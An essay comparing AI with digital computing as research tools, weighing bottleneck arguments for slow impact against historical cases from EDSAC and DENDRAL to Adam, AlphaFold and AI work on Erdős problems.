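# How AI differs from digital computing as a tool of scientific method, and what that implies for its pace

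## The argument that AI will change science as slowly as computers did

Electronic computers entered scientific research in the late 1940s to do arithmetic that people had previously done by hand. A large calculation had required a team of human "computers" with punched-card machines, sometimes for months or years. Mechanical devices gave limited help because each handled a single type of problem, so computing an artillery table and inverting a matrix took different hardware. The ENIAC, completed in 1946, ran about a thousand times faster than its mechanical predecessors, and its operators could program it for new problems.

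The economists Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) give three examples of what followed in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*. Lewis Fry Richardson had explained in 1922 how the weather might be forecast by calculation, but nobody could do the sums fast enough until Jule Charney and colleagues ran them on a computer in 1950. Quantum chemists could at last calculate how electrons arrange themselves in molecules. At Cambridge, the EDSAC computer did the arithmetic that John Kendrew and Max Perutz needed to turn X-ray measurements of protein crystals into three-dimensional structures, work that won them the 1962 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In each case scientists understood the method, at least in principle, before they had a machine to carry it out. Work of this sort is *specified calculation*, in which a person fixes the problem, the method and the test of success in advance,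 and the machine carries out the method.

The AI systems now entering research work differently. A learned model gets its behaviour from examples. Instead of writing rules for the task, its developers adjust a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. Learned models include programs that predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and language models, which learn from text. Developers turn a language model into an *agent* by connecting it to tools that let it work over many steps, searching the literature, writing and running code, or sending instructions to laboratory equipment. Some agents propose hypotheses and design experiments. A *delegated choice* is a research decision of this kind that a scientist leaves to the machine.

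To see where computers and AI help, we can divide research into six stages: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing a test, carrying it out, analysing the results, and checking that the answer is right. The order is only a convenience, since real projects constantly return to earlier stages. In the Cambridge protein work, the computer took over much of the analysis, while people decided that protein structure was worth years of effort, prepared the crystals, took the X-ray measurements and judged whether the resulting structure made sense. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, describe a common view among technologists that AI, by contrast, will enter every part of the process, from summarising past work and generating ideas to running experiments and reviewing the finished papers, but they doubt that this will speed science up.

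### Jones on matrices and hypotheses

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones (2026) notes that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. He explains the gap by pointing out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people "must still decide what matrix to invert, what hypothesis to test". A matrix is a table of numbers, and inverting one is a standard step in solving many equations at once, for instance when a researcher fits a statistical model to data. Inversion could be the hard part of this work before computers made it nearly instant, and now the hard part is knowing which model is worth fitting.

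Someone who expects AI to change science slowly can argue that bottlenecks fully explain the slow effect of computers. Computing made one stage of research take almost no time or effort, but the other stages stayed as they were, so research as a whole sped up much less than the machines' raw speed would suggest. On this view, AI will make a few more stages fast and easy, and the remaining ones will still limit the pace.

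But Jones's list includes deciding which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, and people now try to delegate decisions of this kind to AI agents. If the agents turn out to be good at them, Jones's remark explains both why computing had limited effects and why AI might not share those limits.

Jones falls between the two camps. He thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate economic growth, but he expects the acceleration to be slow to arrive, because large gains require machines to take over the vast majority of the tasks that hold things up. In a May 2026 talk, he gave a rough illustration by comparing these tasks to links in a chain. Making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong would still have only modest effects, because the chain depends on the other three. Choosing a hypothesis is one such task in science, and an agent that does it superbly still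 needs somebody to grow the crystals.

### The argument and its premises

Three terms carry most of the argument.

A *general-purpose technology* is used in many fields, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions around it. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists the steam engine, electricity, computers and the internet as examples and says that AI meets all three conditions.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into regular use, which can trail its invention by a long way.

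A *bottleneck* is a slow but necessary task that limits the speed of the whole process, however fast the other tasks become. Jones and other economists often call it a "weak link" and illustrate it with the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the everyday example of a car, which may have some parts that could handle 300 miles an hour but can go only as fast as its other parts allow.

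With these in hand, the argument from precedent goes as follows.

1. Computing was a general research tool, and AI is another.
2. Computing took decades to change science.
3. The delay came from necessary work that computers did not do.
4. AI leaves the same kind of work undone.
5. So AI will take decades to change science.

Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* comes close to stating this argument in full. Firms bought computers in the 1980s, but economists could not find the benefit in the productivity figures. The gains appeared more than a decade later, in the late 1990s, after organisations had changed how they worked. Blekhman expects science to follow "the same trajectory, and possibly a worse one", for structural reasons that have little to do with how good the AI is.

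Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the same argument about society as a whole. In his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades." Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, separates four steps between a new capability and its effects: developers build a model, they turn it into products, users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step has its own speed limit. The last can be very slow. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the problems the delay causes.

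Premise 3 rests on economic history, most of it about electricity. *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of military technology, attributes the long lag of general-purpose technologies to their heavy demands for complementary inventions, reorganisation and new skills. Industry got its first dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recounts how owners had to replace motors, redesign factories and retrain workers, and predicts a similar redesign for AI. The economist Paul David made the comparison between electricity and computers famous in a 1990 paper, which used the dynamo to explain why computers were taking so long. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, quoted David's description of the electric factory as "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".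 People who now use computers to predict AI's pace are extending a comparison that started with electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should change anyone's mind about their view. That seems right for premises 1 to 3, which concern the past, but less so for premise 4. Whether AI leaves the same work undone depends on what AI can do, so a model that reliably chose good experiments would be directly relevant to that premise.

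### Where the objections land

The challenge to premise 1 is the least serious. *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that the general-purpose label fits AI poorly because developers can embed AI in almost any other technology, which makes it very hard to measure how widespread AI is. This is a fair complaint about measurement, but it gives no reason to expect AI to change science faster or slower than computers did, and the argument from precedent can be made without the label.

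The historical record offers a stronger objection to premises 2 and 3. Aldighieri and Malpassi matched computer installations at 184 American universities to publication data and found that output and citations rose within a decade, with the gains concentrated in subjects that had relied on manual calculation. Computers did take more than a decade to reach all those universities, but they attribute this to price and access. A UNIVAC I cost $1.5 million in 1951. If they are right, part of the delay in computers' effect on science was a wait for machines, and a scientist who can open an AI system in a web browser has no such wait. But computers helped quickly where calculation had been holding a field back, so the analogous prediction for AI is quick gains in fields short of whatever AI supplies, and much less elsewhere.

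Most of the disagreement about AI itself concerns premise 4. The case against it is the second reading of Jones's remark, that computers left the choosing to people and AI may not. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the parts of a workflow AI takes on are seldom the bottleneck, because earlier technologies already made the easy gains and the remaining delays come from regulation and other outside constraints. Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, gives another reason for caution. Many of the great inventions of the past 150 years also automated some of the work of producing ideas, for example through better scientific instruments, yet the long-run growth rate of the US economy did not change. Machines have therefore done part of the researcher's job before, but one that chose hypotheses well would be new, and we can't infer its effects from those earlier instruments.

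A related objection is that AI might improve itself, and so shrink the list of undone tasks faster than computing did. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the system, though they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself in this way.

Even if AI leaves the same kind of work undone as computers did, it does not follow that AI will take decades to change science unless someone also shows that the remaining work is about as large and as slow as it was for computing. AI might leave much less of it, or the work might go faster than it did in 1960. If the undone share stays fixed, it severely limits the overall gain. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) calculates that if 40 per cent of the work goes 90 times faster, the whole gets done only about 65 per cent faster. Duraisamy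 adds, however, that crossing some threshold of machine intelligence could change these proportions.

### Three meanings of pace

People who argue about how fast AI will change science often mean different things by "fast". Some mean how quickly scientists start using AI regularly. Others mean how quickly science produces results that hold up, or how quickly effects appear outside science, such as new medicines, longer lives or higher incomes.

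The sources disagree about how quickly people have adopted AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls the spread of AI use the fastest in history, with hundreds of millions of users in a few years against nearly two decades for personal computing. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this counts people who have access. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users ran one on a given day. They acknowledge that GPT-5, which switches to such a model automatically, then raised the figure dramatically. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) takes a middle position, counting six years from breakthrough to first usable product for both computing and AI, and about four more to a mass standard. That result depends on the choice of milestones, and the paper is generous in treating GPT-2, a 2019 language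 model, as AI's first usable product. All these figures describe the general public or the workplace, so we can infer little from them about what happens in laboratories.

Fast adoption need not mean more findings, since scientists could use AI every day to write papers that nobody needs. Narayanan and Kapoor name research as a field where competition can turn productivity gains into an arms race with little value to society. A 2026 *Nature* paper by Hao and colleagues, cited in The Biologist's *AI won’t fix a broken system*, says in its title that AI tools expand the impact of scientists but contract the focus of science. AI may therefore help individual researchers' careers more than it helps their field.

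Effects outside science add further delays. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed about the economic effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they had different beliefs about how fast AI will progress. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to bottlenecks, which economists consider serious constraints on growth. Conversable Economist expects modest growth for a decade or two, but suggests that better health from AI-assisted research could matter more to human well-being than anything in the growth figures.

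A forecast of how soon a technology will matter can therefore be right about one kind of effect and wrong about another. In 1950, someone could have correctly predicted that computers would soon transform crystallography, and someone else that they would do little for national productivity before the 1990s. The decades in premise 2 come mostly from factories and productivity statistics, which record effects outside science, but the argument from precedent uses them to support a conclusion about science. The closest evidence for the rate of findings is the university record, which shows a shorter wait.

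## What scientists told computers to do, and what they left to the program

Most scientific computing left the choosing to people, but from the 1960s onwards a handful of programs made choices that a chemist or a biologist would otherwise have made. The case for expecting AI to move faster than computers did rests on the assumption that choosing is what makes AI new, so anyone who makes that case has to explain these programs. They also show that computing was not all of one kind, and anyone who thinks it is a good guide to AI has to say which kind they mean.

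### Telling a calculation from a choice

In a specified calculation, people decide in advance on things such as the data, what happens at each step, and how many decimal places the answer needs. The method can contain branches, such as "stop when the error falls below one in a million", because whoever wrote it has already worked out what each branch is for.

A choice counts as delegated when several options might each be reasonable and the scientist acts on whichever one the machine selects. The options might be molecules that could explain a measurement, or experiments that might be worth running next. "Choice" here means only that the selection happened in the machine and that no person had made it beforehand, whether or not the machine has a mind.

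A chess programmer writes rules for picking moves but doesn't pick the moves, and may well lose to the program. So people can write all of a program's rules, and in that sense specify everything it does, while still leaving choices to it. A practical test is to ask who did the job before the machine. If assistants did it from a sheet of instructions, the machine is carrying out a specified calculation, but if it took a trained scientist's judgement, the machine has taken over a choice. This test slightly undervalues what programmers do, because once somebody has written a judgement down as rules, it starts to look like clerical work.

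Scientists can delegate more or less, and a scale of five levels helps to say how much:

1. The machine executes given steps. This is specified calculation.
2. The machine searches a given space for a given goal. People say what the candidates are and what would count as a solution, and the machine picks which candidates to try.
3. The machine proposes hypotheses, meaning claims about the world that somebody still has to test.
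4. The machine chooses experiments, and so decides what new data to collect.
5. The machine chooses the question.

Searching and proposing hypotheses can look alike, since a program may find its hypotheses by searching. But finding a proof settles the matter, while a hypothesis can meet every condition that people set and still be false, so someone has to test it against observations.

The scale ranks decisions by kind, not by difficulty or value. A weather forecast is level 1 and saves lives, while a robot that chooses its own experiments might learn only something minor about yeast. The number of options also matters, because choosing the next experiment from six that a biologist has listed is a much smaller decision than choosing from everything a laboratory could do.

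### Who decided what in the myoglobin work

Kendrew's protein was myoglobin, which binds oxygen in muscle. A crystal of it scatters X-rays into a pattern of spots, which crystallographers call reflections. Each spot corresponds to one wave of electron density running through the crystal, and adding up all the waves gives a map of where the electrons are, and so of where the atoms are. The adding up is a *Fourier synthesis*:

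ρ(x, y, z) = (1/V) Σ |F| cos[2π(hx + ky + lz) − φ]

Here ρ is the density at one point, V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, and the whole numbers h, k and l label a spot. The height of the wave, |F|, is calculated from the spot's brightness. The phase, φ, is the position of the wave's crests, which an X-ray photograph does not record. Perutz showed that crystallographers could recover the phases for a protein by attaching a few heavy atoms to each molecule and seeing how the pattern changed.

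The formula can be calculated without a computer. Gould shows in *Computing before Computers* how crystallographers broke a two-dimensional sum into smaller ones and worked through them with printed strips of numbers. Proteins were difficult because of the amount of arithmetic. Myoglobin gives at least 25,000 reflections, and the whole sum has to be repeated at every point on the map.

Kendrew (1962), in *Myoglobin and the structure of proteins*, his Nobel lecture, goes through the project in enough detail to list the main decisions.

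| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| To work on protein structure, using X-rays | Kendrew and Perutz |
| To use myoglobin, and to get it from sperm whales | Kendrew's group, after trying many species |
| Which heavy atoms to attach | Kendrew's group, after testing several hundred compounds |
| To make a coarse map first, then two finer ones | Kendrew's group |
| How to turn the formula into a program | Kendrew and the computer scientist John Bennett, at the start |
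| The value of the sum at each point | EDSAC I, later EDSAC II and an IBM 7090 |
| Which dense regions were protein chain, iron or liquid | People looking at contour maps on transparent sheets |
| Which chemical group sat at each place on the chain | People, who graded their confidence from 1 (a guess) to 5 |
| Whether the identifications were right | People, partly by comparing them with a separate chemical analysis |

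By the end, computing was far from the slowest part of the work. EDSAC II took about 12 hours to compute the sum for the second map, but the measurements for it required reading the darkness of about a quarter of a million spots on film, a job Kendrew said he would not care to do again.

Even so, a computer can delay a project or make it possible without determining what the project is. Kendrew recalled in *Protein Crystallography and Computing* that if the computer had arrived ten years later, the structures would have come out ten years later, because nobody could have done the calculations by hand.

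The computer's limits also shaped the choices people made. When the three-dimensional work began in 1955, no existing machine was fast enough to handle all 25,000 reflections, and nobody had proved the method, so the group started with a coarse map from only 400. The "people" in the table include some whom the scientific papers barely mention. Allan (2021) studied computing in Cambridge astronomy and crystallography and found that 62 per cent of the crystallography papers' references to operators and programmers were to women, who made up only 13 per cent of the authors. EDSAC I had room for 512 words of data and instructions, so fitting a calculation into it took skill, and some of the people who did this work were probably not authors.

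### Lovelace, Turing and the iron atom

Ada Lovelace made the most famous statement of the view that machines only follow orders. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform." She thought it could do more than arithmetic, and suggested that it might compose music if somebody could express the rules of harmony in a form it could use.

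Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him, partly because he did his own calculations in a hurry. More seriously, he argued that people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can write every rule of a calculation without knowing the answer.

Turing was right about that, but a surprising result does not show that the machine originated anything. When Kendrew's group looked at the second myoglobin map, they were surprised to find that the iron atom sat outside the plane of the flat ring of atoms that holds it. EDSAC II had produced the map by adding up waves and had made no choices. The surprise came from the structure of the whale protein. A program can also make choices and surprise nobody, as BACON did in the 1970s when it arrived at a law of planetary motion that Kepler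 had published in 1619. How surprising a result is depends on how far people can see the consequences of what they already know, so we have to find out separately who made the decisions.

Turing gave a better answer later in the same paper, where he imagined a machine that learned. He thought its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. Lovelace's description does not easily fit such a machine, because it follows some rules that nobody wrote. Her description does fit EDSAC and nearly everything else that scientists ran in the following decades.

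### Computers went where people were already calculating

In *What Difference Did Computers Make?* (2006), the historian Jon Agar compared how scientists first used computers in fields including particle physics, X-ray crystallography, natural history and government administration, which he treated as a kind of social science. He concentrated on the early years because computers were still new, and scientists wrote down what they thought was changing. He found that scientists mostly adopted computers for work that people had already organised as routine calculation. *Personal computing* (2014), a post on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, makes the same generalisation about fields from physics to sociology, and adds that it held even where people later described the computer as transformative.

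According to *The Roots of Bioinformatics*, crystallographers went from home-made analogue devices to punched-card machines in the late 1940s, and then to EDSAC and other computers of its time. At each step they already knew what calculation they needed and wanted a faster way to do it.

Agar had only a few cases, but statistics from American universities support the same conclusion. *Computers and Science* (2026) measures the share of each subject's papers from 1940 to 1944, before computers, that used manual or mechanical calculation. That share strongly predicts how widely computers later spread in the subject. The life and health sciences, where researchers had calculated less, lagged behind.

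The pattern fits how computers entered a field better than what happened afterwards. Economists first used them for statistical techniques they had long wanted, but the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How the computer transformed economics and didn't* points out that economists also ended up with techniques they had not thought of, such as simulations and matching algorithms. *It's computers, stupid* (2017) argues that better hardware was necessary for economics to become more applied, but cannot by itself explain how and why it did. Tedre and Denning's *Shifting Identities in Computing* (2017) describes how simulation eventually began to compete with experiment, until some scientists called computation a third way of doing science, alongside theory and experiment.

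Agar's finding partly counts against the argument from precedent. Computers spread quickly through calculation because people had already spent decades turning it into steps that a clerk could follow. Nobody had done the same for choosing a hypothesis, so anyone who wanted a program to do that first had to write down how to make the judgement.

### Five attempts to write the judgement down

#### A proof by search

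In 1933 the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three simple axioms were enough to produce Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of the axioms say that the order and grouping of "or" make no difference. The third is the equation

not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) = x

For 63 years, nobody could prove that the axioms were enough or find a counterexample. In October 1996, EQP, a program William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after searching for about eight days.

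EQP started with the axioms and combined equations to get new ones. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly, so success depended on which pair the program combined next. It chose by a rule that favoured short equations. McCune supplied that rule and adjusted the settings. The target also came from a person. Steve Winker had already shown that the conjecture would follow from a simpler statement, and EQP proved that statement. The program was at level 2, because it chose its own route through a space that people had defined, towards a target they had set. The proof was still a real mathematical result, and it solved a problem that Alfred Tarski, one of the leading logicians of the century, had failed to solve.

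#### Molecules from fragments

DENDRAL, a program that the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum began at Stanford in 1965, proposed hypotheses about the structure of unknown molecules. Chemists can study an unknown compound with a mass spectrometer, which breaks its molecules into charged fragments and records their masses. Working back from the fragments to the molecule is hard because there are so many candidates. For example, the atoms in a simple hydrocarbon with 20 carbons can be arranged in 366,319 ways.

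The program took in the compound's chemical formula and its spectrum of fragment masses. It used the spectrum to work out which groups of atoms had to be present and which could not be. An algorithm by Lederberg then listed every arrangement that met those conditions and obeyed the rules of chemical bonding. The program predicted the spectrum each arrangement would produce and ranked the arrangements by how well the predictions matched the real spectrum.

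The top candidate was a hypothesis, because it could fit the spectrum and still be the wrong molecule. DENDRAL did well on families of compounds for which the Stanford chemists had given it good rules about how molecules break apart, and it was of little use on others. So the team wrote a second program, Meta-DENDRAL, to propose the rules. People gave it molecules of known structure with their spectra, and it looked for regularities in how the molecules broke. In 1976 a chemistry journal published minor but new rules for a group of steroids, which Meta-DENDRAL had learned from such examples.

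#### Laws from columns of numbers

BACON, developed by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon from the late 1970s, searched numerical data for laws using a few simple rules of thumb. If two quantities rose together, it computed their ratio. If one rose while the other fell, it computed their product. If a quantity stayed constant, it reported that as a law.

Suppose three planets lie at distances 1, 4 and 9 from their sun and take 1, 8 and 27 units of time to go round it.

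| | Planet A | Planet B | Planet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, D | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Period, P | 1 | 8 | 27 |
| D/P | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| D²/P | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| D³/P² | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law, which the program reached in three steps.

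Kepler took years to find his law, but comparing him with BACON is unfair to him. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter complained in 1992 that BACON received only the relevant quantities, already in the right form. Kepler had to pick out distance and period from everything else he knew or believed about the planets. An experiment that Simon ran with Yulin Qin supports the complaint. They gave 14 people the same two columns of numbers without saying what the numbers measured, and four found the law. Simon took this as evidence that discovery is ordinary problem-solving. That may be true of the part he tested, but if four of 14 people could find the law from a table, most of Kepler's achievement must have been in making the table.

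BACON therefore proposed hypotheses, though only from a very small set, and it is remembered for finding laws that people already knew. Later programs relied less on people to prepare the data. In 2009 an algorithm by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell found physical laws in measurements of moving objects such as a pendulum. Lipson still told Discover that a human scientist "needs to give meaning to it all."

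#### Papers that nobody had read together

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, thought that published research contained discoveries nobody had noticed, because the findings behind them were split between journals with different readers. In 1986 he found an example. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go cold and white, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Swanson was the first to connect these findings, and he suggested fish oil as a treatment. In a small controlled trial in 1989, it helped patients who had Raynaud's alone but not those who had it as a result of another disease. In 1988 he also proposed a link between magnesium and migraine, and later trials of magnesium gave mixed results.

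The computer did rather little here, though people often cite this as an early computer discovery. Swanson used it to search databases, and he read the papers himself. Arrowsmith, the software he later wrote with Neil Smalheiser, took two sets of article titles and listed the words they shared, leaving out uninformative ones. This narrowed the options for the user, who decided which words might mean something and proposed the hypothesis. I would put Arrowsmith at level 2 and credit the fish oil discovery mostly to Swanson.

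#### A robot with a freezer full of yeast

In 2009, Ross King's team at Aberystwyth and colleagues at Cambridge announced Adam, a robot they had built that chose experiments as well as hypotheses. Adam worked on "orphan" enzymes in baker's yeast. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and orphans are those that biologists think the yeast must have, though they don't know which genes make them.

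Adam used databases and standard software for comparing genes to pick out yeast genes that might code for the missing enzyme. If a gene did code for it, yeast without that gene should grow differently when given certain nutrients. So the program chose a strain with the gene deleted and nutrients that should reveal the difference. The robot then took the strain from a freezer, grew it and measured its growth. The software tested whether the growth curves differed and went on to the next cycle. The hardware could start more than a thousand such experiments a day, each lasting up to five days.

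Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. The growth data supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. King's team found that biologists already had strong evidence for six others, and that Adam had counted those enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. The team also purified the proteins from three genes that Adam had linked to one enzyme and confirmed by hand that all three catalyzed that enzyme's reaction, which may have solved a 50-year-old puzzle.

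People supplied a great deal of what Adam needed. It relied on a logical model of yeast metabolism covering about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals. University of Cambridge (2009) credits the biologists Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir with helping to build that model, designing the basic format of the experiments, and working out afterwards why human scientists had missed the genes. Adam ran only one type of experiment. It took a ready-made strain rather than deleting genes itself, added up to four of six available nutrients, and monitored its growth.

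The University of Cambridge says that the researchers believed Adam was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge independently. That seems too strong, given Meta-DENDRAL's rules and the Robbins proof. Adam was new because it went from a hypothesis to a physical experiment and back without a person making the decisions in between. King's team raised Lovelace's objection to their own work, that Adam's discoveries might already have been implicit in what they gave it. They accepted that the knowledge was modest, but not that it was trivial.

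### The line runs inside computing

DENDRAL proposed hypotheses in the 1960s and Adam chose experiments in 2009, both without anything like a modern language model. Scientists delegated such choices to some computer programs, such as DENDRAL, but not to others, such as Kendrew's, so delegation doesn't separate AI from computing. Their creators called some of these programs artificial intelligence at the time, but the programs ran on ordinary computers, from rules that people had mostly written by hand. Defining AI as any program that makes choices would restore the separation only by changing what "AI" means.

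None of the five programs chose its question. Robbins posed his own conjecture, Swanson picked the diseases, and King's team decided that orphan enzymes were worth studying with a robot. Each program also chose from a narrow set of options that experts had spent a long time preparing. If AI is different, it should handle a wider range of options and need less preparation by people, as well as get higher on the scale.

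For AI systems that propose hypotheses and choose experiments, DENDRAL and its successors are a closer precedent than the usual one, the spread of machines that carried out specified calculations. Those programs spread much less than ordinary computing did. By the 1990s most laboratories had a computer, but very few had a program that suggested what to do with it. Anyone who argues that AI will be fast because it can choose is therefore relying on a feature that earlier programs had, in a small way, without much effect.

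### Why so few laboratories used them

Most scientists in 2005 were still not using anything like DENDRAL, even though computers had become much faster. Tedre and Denning put the improvement in chips at a factor of 30 every ten years, which makes 810,000 over four decades. Part of the reason this speed didn't help more is that the possibilities in a blind search multiply with each step. If every extra step multiplies them by ten, a machine 810,000 times faster can look only about six steps further ahead. If this was the obstacle, more computing power alone will do little for AI, and progress will depend on whether systems learn where to look.

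A more convincing explanation is that people had to enter the knowledge by hand. Feigenbaum called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. DENDRAL, which he helped build, could deal with a new family of compounds only after chemists had worked out the rules for it. Adam's model of yeast would not have helped it study mice. Crystallographers met the same problem. In 1991 David Watkin and colleagues described software for working out a crystal's structure that was "able to take decisions at each critical point of the analysis". But Watkin, in *History of the Computing Schools*, says they eventually realised that it was easier to teach chemists some crystallography than to teach programs sophisticated chemistry.

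This explanation should most encourage people who expect AI to be fast. The need to write out knowledge as rules held back the earlier programs in every new field. A language model picks up a good deal of chemistry and biology from text, so most of that work may no longer be necessary. But the explanation doesn't account for every program. EQP needed almost no knowledge of mathematics beyond three axioms, and Arrowsmith needed little more than article titles, yet neither became a standard tool.

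Swanson's work suggests another obstacle. A program that lists possible connections between papers saves reading at first, but somebody then has to go through the list and run a trial. Swanson took some months at a library and a computer terminal to come up with fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's, but nobody knew whether it worked until doctors had tested it on patients. If this was what stopped such programs from spreading, AI could make matters worse by producing far more suggestions than anybody can follow up. It would help most in fields such as mathematics, where a machine can also do the testing easily.

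Some of these programs may also have spread until people stopped noticing them. Software now solves the structures of many small molecules with hardly any intervention, and crystallographers regard it as part of their equipment. Chemists regard some of the methods they use to list candidate molecules in the same way. If this happened often, the record of delegating choices to programs before modern AI is better than it looks, and AI might also spread quietly, one narrow task at a time. I doubt this explains most of the gap, because these programs succeeded where there were few options and a clear test. Choosing experiments in biology, as Adam did, did not become routine in this way.

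The explanation that most favours the argument from precedent is that scientists were never short of ideas. A yeast laboratory has more ideas than it has time to test, even without a machine to supply them. If this explanation is right, better AI will not change much until testing gets faster too.

Kendrew's group had to find heavy atoms that would attach to myoglobin in the right places. They had no sound theory to guide them, so they tested several hundred compounds to find two or three that worked. Kendrew said in 1962 that a rational solution to this problem would do more than any other single factor to open up the field. A program that could have identified the promising compounds would have saved years of laboratory work, even though each remaining test would have taken just as long.

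## Which scientific choices AI systems now make

Recent AI systems choose from much larger sets of options than DENDRAL or Adam did, and experts do much less to prepare them. They are not much higher on the five-level scale, since Adam was already at level 4, and people dispute whether any system has reached level 5 by choosing its own question. The quality of the systems' choices varies widely and seems to depend mostly on whether a machine can quickly detect a bad choice.

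### AlphaFold and a problem that people simplified

Kendrew's group took years to get one protein's structure from X-rays. AlphaFold2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts a structure from the protein's sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that form its chain. Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, describe what the developers gave it. The input is the sequence, similar sequences from other organisms, and any known structures for those similar sequences. The output is a position for each atom and a confidence score for each amino acid. During training, the developers' error measure compares the predicted positions with the real ones, and the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the error.

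The main evidence comes from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so positions that vary together across many species are probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain. The network learns to turn these patterns into distances, then moves the pieces of the chain into place. AlphaFold2 cut the average error from 0.3 nanometres to 0.1, about the width of an atom, which was precise enough for biologists to use.

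People made the decision that contributed most to this. The original folding problem was to work out how a loose protein chain moves into its final shape. AlphaFold2's developers chose to predict only the final shape, because biologists had collected many protein sequences, which help to predict the shape but barely help with the movement. As a result, the program does less well on proteins with few informative relatives, such as antibodies, and at predicting the effect of a new mutation.

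Training AlphaFold2 was a search at level 2, since people defined both the space of possible networks and the measure of success. Using the finished program is closer to level 1. A biologist enters a sequence and gets a structure, much as Kendrew entered measurements and got a map. The predicted structure can be wrong, so it is a hypothesis in the same narrow sense as DENDRAL's molecules, but the biologist still chooses which protein to study.

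Language models can now do the harder job of designing a protein that binds to a given target. Anthropic reports in *Claude accelerates protein design* that between 22 and 35 per cent of the designs by its model Claude bound successfully, against 10 to 15 per cent in a typical design campaign. Outside laboratories tested the designs, and pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that Claude found a binder for 14 of the 15 targets. Researchers had picked well-studied targets, so the success rate on an unfamiliar protein could well be lower. This is still level 2, though the number of possible proteins is vastly larger than anything DENDRAL had to list.

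### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics gives the clearest view of how good machine search has become, because a computer can check a proof without a laboratory. The research organisation Epoch AI used Lean, a programming language in which proofs can be checked automatically, to build a test from the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems, picked 68 of the 652 still open in August 2026. He chose those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it.

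Each AI model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could use mathematical software and an offline library of papers. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra a larger budget and more attempts.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
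|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000. None of the 172 attempts at the other problems worked. Astra solved two problems every time, so luck explains only part of the results, and a few more attempts made no difference on most of the list.

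Within two months, by 29 October 2026, mathematicians and AI systems between them had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That is a quarter of the problems, which Bloom had chosen for their difficulty. This share is not a success rate and may overstate what AI systems can do, because AI companies say little about how many problems they tried or what they spent. Astra's score of 2 out of 68, by contrast, probably understates what it could do, because it had to write its proofs in Lean, which can make them much longer. An earlier OpenAI model had settled another Erdős problem, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, with an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines in Lean.

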